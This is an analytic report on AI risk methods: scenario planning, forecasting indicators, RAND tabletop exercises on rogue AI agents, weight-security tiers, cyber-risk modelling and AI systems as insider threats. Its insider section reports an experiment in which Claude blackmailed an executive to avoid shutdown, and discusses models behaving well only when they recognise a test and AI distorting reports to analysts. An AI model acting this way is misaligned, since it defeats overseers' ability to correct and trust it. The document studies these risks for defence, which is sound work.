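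| **Many groups have comparable systems** | Buyers and insurers judge the risks. Indicator: insurers set prices by independent test results | Dangerous abilities spread unnoticed. Indicator: investigators cannot tell which model carried out an attack |

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In one, "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had outside experts review drafts of its AI scenarios and consulted the people behind other scenarios. Such consultation probably catches mistakes, but it also means that when two scenario sets agree, neither independently confirms the other.

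Scenarios can test a policy even if nobody knows how probable they are. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends them for this reason, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting gives reliable predictions about AI. A policy that works in all four futures above is safer than one that works only if outsiders can test models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a stricter test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). A policy passes if someone can write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals for managing AGI would fail, because the writer has to say who acts, when, and what everyone else does in response.

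### Judging an indicator

Policymakers want warning signs of dangerous AI. At a January meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and a group of security experts discussed which signs might mark a shift to more general and autonomous systems. An event is useful as an indicator only if it is more probable in one scenario than in another. Rising spending on AI chips, for example, is easy to observe but would probably happen in all four of the scenarios above.

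The likelihood ratio measures this difference:

likelihood ratio = P(indicator if future A is coming) / P(indicator if future B is coming)

An analyst who sees an indicator multiplies the odds of future A against future B by the ratio of the indicator's probability in A to its probability in B. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts who were worried about AI for the probability that it would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The average answer was 16.8 per cent. The study also asked about possible warning events. In one, called "administrative disempowerment", AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking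 part in a national election.

Five experts answered this question. On average they gave the event a 37 per cent chance and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.9, which would raise 16.8 per cent to about 32. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the two probabilities in the ratio:

P(event if extinction is coming) = 1.9 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70

P(event if it is not) = (1 − 0.32) × 0.37 / (1 − 0.168) ≈ 0.30

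The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. The experts' odds of extinction start at 0.168 / 0.832, or about 0.20. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives about 0.47, which is again a probability of 32 per cent. If 2030 passes without the event, the experts should lower their estimate to about 8 per cent.

A more probable event can be a worse indicator. The experts gave a 66 per cent chance that, after a costly incident by 2030, developers or other experts would conclude that a top company's AI had behaved deceptively. But they thought this would multiply the risk by only 1.1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. They apparently expected such an incident whether or not AI was on course to cause a catastrophe.

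These ratios are based on the beliefs of five experts, not on observed frequencies. The averages also hide disagreement, since one expert gave administrative disempowerment only a 5 per cent chance but would have tripled their estimate of extinction if it happened. The ratio of 2.3 may not match any one expert's view.

An indicator can also fail because of its wording. Another of the study's warning events is that, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million after it seeks power by, for example, hacking or acquiring resources. This indicator depends on the developers' reaction as well as the system's behaviour. If a company noticed the behaviour and kept the system running, the danger would be greater but the indicator would not register it.

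### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues wanted a systematic way to find good indicators. AI experts and skilled forecasters had disagreed about extinction, which raised the question of what evidence could change either side's mind. The researchers' method, the conditional tree, starts with the outcome of interest and works through earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then suggested events that were at least 10 per cent likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise the estimate. They chose the best event, or a combination of several, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.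 They wrote 75 questions from the interviews, with precise rules for deciding the answers.

They then scored a selection of the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. For an event with probability p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. If U is extinction and c is the warning event, the value of a question is

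H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U if c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U if not c))]

The term in square brackets is the uncertainty the person expects to have after learning the answer. Dividing the result by H(P(U)) gives the share of the original uncertainty that the question would remove, which allows comparisons between people who start with very different estimates.

By this measure, an improbable event can be worth watching for if it would change a forecaster's estimate enough. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1 per cent and administrative disempowerment at 0.5 per cent, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10 per cent if disempowerment happened. Learning whether it happened would reduce the forecaster's expected uncertainty about extinction from 0.0079 to 0.0059, or by about 25 per cent.

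Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought the risk of extinction was low, rated questions from the interviews and popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The table gives the top three from the interviews and the top two from the websites:

| Question | Source | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills more than a million people by 2050, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
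| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Websites | 0.27% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter. It is weaker evidence for the tree, because the experts had a cash incentive to write questions about extinction and the websites' users were not trying to. Asking the same experts for their best questions without a tree would be a fairer comparison.

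The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. The superforecaster who would have raised the extinction estimate a hundredfold accounted for most of the average score for administrative disempowerment. Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimates and one would have lowered theirs. Averaging can also distort the measure. The experts' average answers, used above for the likelihood ratio, would imply that the question on administrative disempowerment removes about 10 per cent of their uncertainty, but their individual scores averaged only 1.26 per cent.

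A high-scoring question might still lead people to the wrong conclusion, because the score depends on how they expect to react and not on whether they would be right. Shared questions may also miss the reason for a disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often divide a problem into different parts, so a question central to one person's reasoning may have no place in another's.

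### Exercises on AI crises

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis while organisers record what they try to do. Girven, of RAND, reports that the organisation ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios about AGI. The aim was to find out what decisions, abilities and plans a government might need, and Girven says the sessions were not meant to predict the future.

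One of the scenarios deals directly with loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Fifty people took part in all, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest mainly researchers. They played the president's most senior security advisers for two hours, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead.

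In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, for no known reason.

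The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and might require the United States to mobilise around Taiwan. If AI agents were acting alone, the players wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. A government could hardly do both, and if it wrongly blamed China in the first week, it could lose the help it needed a week later. So the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

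The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly, since private companies own most of them and many come from abroad. In the second half, they wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one session realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links needed to coordinate any response.

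The finding about blame partly results from the exercise's design, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and then revealed a surprising one. Some of the missing plans may also exist in classified form, unknown to the researchers who made up most of the players. But all 11 players in the last session were current or former officials, and players in every session doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. RAND planned to repeat the exercise and give players some of the abilities they had lacked, such as rapid identification of the attacker. This would help show whether those abilities led to better decisions or were merely things players wanted under pressure.

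Definitions can matter as much as facts in these exercises. In another RAND scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already done so. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

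European officials had similar trouble deciding what they were facing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. They played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough.

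The Intelligence Rising game covers years of competition instead of a single crisis. Four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies, choose their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among possible AI technologies and takes at most two policy actions, so it has to leave some problems unaddressed. A facilitator decides the outcomes, based partly on the teams' budgets and their scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

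Gruetzemacher and colleagues held structured interviews with the three senior facilitators to draw lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising, that teams often made international agreements that later came under strain, and that cyber security and sudden crises repeatedly changed the course of a game. These are the recollections of people who helped design the game, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game also starts in race-like conditions, so it can show how players behave in a race but not whether the race was avoidable.

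The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to help write *AI 2027*, a single detailed scenario published in 2025. It follows the development of AI over a few years and has two alternative endings. The writers ran about 25 exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They call the scenario a best guess and recommend neither ending. Exercises help scenario writers because players who want to win will try moves that a lone author would overlook, but the exercises don't show how likely those moves are in real life.

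### Vivid stories and probabilities

How often an outcome occurs in a game does not show how likely it is in the real world. If AI systems seized power in 30 of 43 games, the 70 per cent figure would reflect the rules, the facilitators' rulings and the choice of players. Running another hundred games would make the figure more precise but not a better estimate of the real risk.

Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the previous ones have. A reader may find every step believable, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts. The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because one detailed story about it is improbable, when many other routes might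 lead to it.

McCaslin and colleagues found suggestive evidence that working through scenarios changes estimates. In July 2023 their superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent on average. In early 2024, seven of them estimated the probability of 16 combinations of four warning events, and the risk of extinction in each. The group's overall estimate was now 0.94 per cent. Two had raised their estimates about fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and from 1 to 4.2 per cent, and the other five had not changed theirs.

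The researchers thought the exercise might have caused the increase, but several months of news about AI might also have done so. Part of the increase also seems to come from the arithmetic, since the two changes alone would have brought the seven forecasters' average to no more than about 0.8 per cent. If the exercise did have an effect, it was not necessarily a bias, because the two forecasters may have noticed routes to disaster that they had missed before. Organisers of tabletop exercises could learn more by asking players for probabilities before and after a session, and asking a similar group that had not played the same questions.

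### Combining scenarios with forecasts

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) is RAND's most recent publication on how these methods fit together, and it is aimed at intelligence analysts in general. It argues that forecasting should support established techniques such as scenario planning and red team analysis, not replace them. It says forecasting would add well-designed questions and a clearer expression of uncertainty to work that analysts already do. The proposal is modest but sensible, given how little the agencies used forecasting platforms that were separate from their normal work.

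Agachi and colleagues describe a method for combining scenarios with forecasting. Like Foretell, it breaks scenarios down into questions that forecasters can answer. A team using it keeps the questions with the highest value of information and updates the scenarios as the forecasts change. If an answer contradicts one of the scenarios' main assumptions, the team revises the scenarios before briefing policymakers.

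Players in RAND's loss-of-control exercise wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with AI agents that nobody controls. A team could ask forecasters, "Will the United States and China announce a channel for reporting AI loss-of-control incidents before 1 January 2028?" If they put the chance at 5 per cent, the next exercise should start without a channel, and the players should have to find another way to convince China that the attack was not American.

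## Modelling adversaries

In RAND's exercises, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. Adversary modelling starts the work of identifying attackers before a crisis, by describing who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what would stop them.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Analysts usually divide a threat into capability, intent and opportunity, and an attack needs all three. Capability is what attackers can do with their skills, staff, money and tools. Intent is what they want and how much they will risk to get it. Opportunity is a way in, such as a flaw in a bank's software that the attackers can reach.

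When an attacker uses an AI model, the capability that matters is uplift, the difference between what they can do with the model and without it. Testing the model alone does not measure uplift, because a model that greatly helps a beginner may add little for an expert. Opportunity includes access to the model as well as to the victim. Attackers can get around a company's safeguards, download a publicly available model, or steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that encode its abilities.

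AI can affect intent, because better odds can change who thinks an attack is worthwhile. Suppose a fraud costs $2,000 to attempt, succeeds 5 per cent of the time and pays $20,000 when it does. The average attempt loses $1,000. If AI halves the cost and doubles the success rate, the average attempt makes $1,000. People who used to ignore this fraud now have a reason to try it, even if they are no greedier than before.

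### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

The best-known adversary model in AI concerns theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because a thief who has them can run the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. It sorts attacks into five tiers by the resources behind them and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attacks in the matching tier.

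| Tier and security level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee |
| 4 | 100, with state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
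| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by a leading state |

The tiers describe operations, not organisations, so a leading intelligence agency might mount a fourth-tier operation against one company and a fifth-tier one against another.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and used the experts' opinions to score how feasible each was for each tier, from 1 to 5. The score combined all three parts of a threat: whether a typical company would have the weakness, whether the attackers could exploit it, and whether they would be willing to. The framework generally introduced a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods were feasible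 only for the top two tiers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

Combining the three parts makes the scores easy to use but hard to update. If a state became more willing to risk a diplomatic crisis, its scores should rise, but readers cannot tell how much of each score reflects willingness.

The definitions also use probability words without numerical ranges. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority ones. Each feasibility score covers a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a company's defences stop 95 per cent of fourth-tier operations and it faces ten with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The leading cyber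 powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against AI companies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a fifth-tier operation. Much of the evidence that might settle this is secret, so the framework's top levels rest more on informed opinion than its detailed lists of defences suggest. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

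*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), one of two later projects to extend the framework, applies it to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It keeps the five attacker tiers but raises the number of attack methods to 44. A model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast data leaves, but a person can pass on a valuable research idea in a short conversation. The 20 experts consulted for the project considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and approaching former employees. However, a stolen idea is useful only to someone with the chips and engineers to apply it.

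*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for reaching the top level, SL5, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director. It would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights even if other defences failed. The project's goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on work that has to start years ahead. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies' security at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not the better-resourced state groups.

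### Safety frameworks sorted by attacker

AI companies use similar categories to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. By November 2025 at least 12 had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and compare test results with those thresholds, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows.

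Several risk thresholds in AI developers' policies specify whom the model would help. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model crossed the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed the higher threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. OpenAI's framework of the same year rated a model's biological and chemical abilities "high" if the model gave meaningful help to novices making known threats, and "critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

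Novices are the first adversary to consider because they far outnumber state weapons programmes, and lack of skill is the main thing stopping the few who want to cause mass casualties. State programmes already have skilled staff, so an AI model has to be much more capable before it helps them. This ordering assumes that some novices do want to cause mass casualties and would overcome the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials.

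Companies also specify in their frameworks which thieves their security should stop. Anthropic's standard for models near the lower weapons threshold required protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for models that could do AI research largely without people.

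The states best able to steal a model gain least from one that mainly helps novices. The larger danger from such a theft may be that the thieves sell or publish the weights, or lose them to someone else. A framework that covers only the first thief's use of the model would miss this danger.

Such thresholds also measure the model's abilities rather than the harm that would follow, so they can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

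### Putting numbers on AI-enabled cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm itself. The study, published in December 2025 and led by the non-profit SaferAI, expressed risk as expected financial loss per year:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

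Suppose 100 gangs each make five attempts a year, 4 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20 per cent, the loss would rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, to about $20.7 million. Modest improvements in several parts of an attack can therefore double the harm, although a test of any one part would show little change.

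The researchers first built nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, using RAND's tiers for the attackers. The scenarios range from an amateur sending fraudulent invoices to a top-tier state stealing secrets. For each one, the researchers used past cases, industry statistics and police reports to estimate a baseline for the four factors, assuming AI gave attackers no significant help. They broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods with 14 categories, such as getting in, moving between machines and extracting data. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds.

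**The network.** A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which each one's probability depends on those that point to it. Here the AI's benchmark score, B, points to every factor that AI might change. The probability that an attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where s₁ is success at the first step, and each later term is the chance of success given that the previous step worked. Small gains add up here too. An attack with ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance, succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 95 per cent raises the total to 60 per cent.

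The team used two benchmarks as evidence of what an AI model could do for an attacker. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. "State of the art" meant the best scores in late 2025, which were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. "Saturated" meant that AI could reliably do every task in both.

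No data link benchmark scores to the number of successful intrusions into company networks, so people had to estimate the connection. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, but still required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Each set contained a best guess, a low and a high value, and the expert's degree of confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

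For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The simulation drew values at random from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplied them through the network and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible losses for each scenario instead of a single figure.

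State-of-the-art AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for the amateur fraudster. Saturated AI raised losses significantly further. No factor dominated across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which poses a difficulty for frameworks that start with the novice.

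The study's most important test compared the language model's estimates with those of human experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine results therefore depend on a model whose estimates of total risk differed greatly from the experts' in the only scenario where the two could be compared. The experts may have been wrong, since one of them put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently ignoring the baseline, and nobody knows the true answer.

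The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk reveal another weakness. They were espionage by a top-tier state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model reasoned that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. Murray and colleagues also noticed that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This matters because, for quantities, they calculated the average of a distribution as

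mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is estimated at a minimum of zero, a most likely value of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million. The mean is $4 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $2.5 million, the mean falls to about $1.2 million. The expected loss drops by 70 per cent even though the estimator does not think AI has made a typical attack less harmful. The espionage result also fits poorly with the state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic had reported a month earlier, in which Claude carried out most of the work.

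The largest increase was for the amateur fraudster, whose attack depends on persuasive emails, which neither benchmark tests. The language model cited AI's ability to write such emails, but this came from its general training, not from the benchmark scores that were supposed to be the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also set the state-of-the-art score on Cybench, so it was partly judging the danger of its own abilities.

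The researchers left out improvements in defence because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster, and they assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. Both choices raise the estimates. But the method underestimates the risk from new kinds of attack. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

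Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The structure is more useful, because someone who rejects a result can find the number that led to it and propose another. The obvious next step is to have human experts estimate a second scenario, preferably one where insurers' records could later show whose estimates were closer.

### Mirror-imaging and the race with China

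The SaferAI model can represent criminals' intent as the number of people who attempt an attack. A rival state, however, is a single actor whose leaders may keep their aims secret, and analysts who lack evidence about those aims may project their own onto the leaders. Red team analysis is meant to prevent this error, known as mirror-imaging.

Analysts can hold on to an assumption about an adversary's reasoning despite a lot of contrary evidence. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, recalls that Israel had many reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations before the war of October 1973. Israeli intelligence underestimated the importance of these reports because it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority, a condition Egypt's leaders were not applying.

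In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar judgement about AI. The first recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too.

The report described heavy Chinese investment in AI, military interest in it, and a 2017 national plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. This evidence would be just as likely if China's leaders wanted better factories, weapons and surveillance as if they were racing to build AGI, so it does little to distinguish the two. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), arguing that the commission had not shown that the Chinese government was racing for AGI.

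The commission could have discussed some better evidence. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many tasks. An American reader who already thinks of AI as a race to AGI will tend to choose the first meaning. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had also said plainly that the company's goal was AGI.

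The companies' ambitions became clearer in 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February that AGI was the company's primary aim, and in September he spoke of going on to superintelligence. The government's published priorities were different. At a Politburo study session in April, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August, aimed for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

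China's treatment of American chips is more revealing, because it involved a sacrifice. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large Chinese companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials were blocking a much better chip, the H200, and later that Beijing had approved some purchases. A government that put reaching AGI first would probably have bought every chip it could, whereas one willing to accept slower progress in AI to build a domestic chip industry might do what China did.

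The gap of six to nine months that American company officials described in 2026 is evidence about capability, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese state wants. On the public record, leading Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with their government's support, but the evidence for a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project is weak. A secret programme could exist, although its chips and power stations would be hard to hide.

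Critics of the commission could make the opposite mistake by assuming that Chinese leaders will stay cautious because a sensible person would. Intent can change quickly, especially in response to a rival. If Congress had funded a race in 2024, China might well have raced too, and the commission's claim would have looked like a good forecast.

### AI systems as insiders

RAND put insiders in the same tier as criminal gangs because defending against either takes similar investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise than gangs, but they already have access. Some security specialists now apply the idea of an insider to AI systems, which increasingly have passwords, access to confidential files and permission to act.

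*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". It compares human and AI insiders on characteristics including intent, outside influence, concealment, timing, access and competence. An AI system might arrive with a hidden fault, as an infiltrator arrives with a hidden loyalty, or go wrong later because someone has tampered with its instructions. It might also gain access gradually, as employees do when they change jobs and keep their old permissions.

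The comparison matters more as governments adopt AI. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI systems to human insiders who had authorised access to secrets, such as Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published it, notes that AI models now run on classified American military networks. According to Graves, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help analysts draft key judgements and check drafts against tradecraft standards.

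Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, thinks the questions used in counterintelligence are the right ones to ask about AI systems, but only those with trusted access, some freedom to act, and influence over what an institution believes. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer has an accuracy problem, but a system that decides which reports an analyst sees is closer to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 and could shape how his colleagues understood Moscow.

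The history of human spies suggests that routine checks are not enough. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. Robert Hanssen spied for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence, and the FBI caught him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Insiders who understand how an organisation checks on them can behave well when they expect to be checked. A capable AI model may be able to do something similar if it recognises a test.

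Some practical lessons transfer easily. Organisations can give an AI system only the access its task requires, require a second person to approve dangerous actions, and reassess the system regularly. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned AI a distinct form of insider threat and expect defences against foreign states to cover much of it. For instance, a limit on outgoing data works whether a spy or the model itself is trying to copy the weights. It would not stop a model from sabotaging research it had permission to carry out. Thiergart and colleagues' first draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI.

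Other parts of personnel security have no obvious equivalent for AI models. Counterintelligence officers look for motives of money, ideology, coercion and ego. A financial investigation helped to expose Ames, but an AI model has no finances to investigate. Human insiders usually act alone or in small groups, whereas every copy of a model can share the same fault. Having a second copy approve the first one's work is therefore a much weaker safeguard than having a second person approve a colleague's.

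AI systems are in some ways easier to examine than people. Developers can copy a model, pause it, run it through thousands of situations and look for signs of what is happening inside it. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a model in a day with enough resources, whereas judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. Graves argues that an agency should therefore meet a higher standard, since it will have less excuse for failing to look.

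The hardest difference concerns intent. Martin and Mercer accepted that a model's "intent" might mean its design, its instructions, or behaviour that nobody planned, and warned against reading human deceit into misleading output. They also thought an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owners were about to retire it, since current models are not self-aware. Two months later, in June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude, running a fictional company's email account, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, and most of them sometimes resorted to blackmail in similar set-ups.

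The experiment was artificial, and Graves reports that a later model's blackmail rate was near zero. But it shows the risk of assuming that a system without human motives will not do what a person with those motives would do. Anthropic attributes the blackmail to stories Claude had absorbed about machines that resist being switched off. If that is right, the model could behave like a threatened employee without feeling threatened.

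The opposite inference is also unsafe, because someone who starts with the insider analogy may look for concealment and disloyalty and miss a system that does harm openly while trying to finish its task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment when its models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Treating those models as traitors would be another case of mirror-imaging, applied to a machine instead of a foreign government.

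The British government's authority on personnel security used to define an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, their access for unauthorised purposes. Since 2023 it has counted anyone with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Martin and Mercer, who point out the change, mildly disapprove of it because it makes everyone an insider. The broader definition is useful for AI systems because an organisation can list what each system can access and change without first deciding whether the system has intentions.

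Graves proposes a similar record for intelligence agencies, showing which data each AI system used and which reports it helped to write. If a system turned out to have distorted its summaries for six months, the developer could fix the model, but the agency would still have to find the affected judgements and warn the people who had relied on them. It would have to do this whether the system had been deceiving its users or had simply been bad at summarising.

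## The IARPA forecasting tournament

The SaferAI study of cyber attacks relied on nine experts' estimates, and nobody knew which of them were good at estimating. Organisers of a forecasting tournament can find this out, because many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers later score the forecasts. Much of the evidence about skill in forecasting world politics comes from the tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran from 2011 to 2015 under its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE).

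### How the tournament worked

Five university-based teams competed. The intelligence agencies set the questions, 85 of which closed in the first year and 114 in the second. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others covered oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent.

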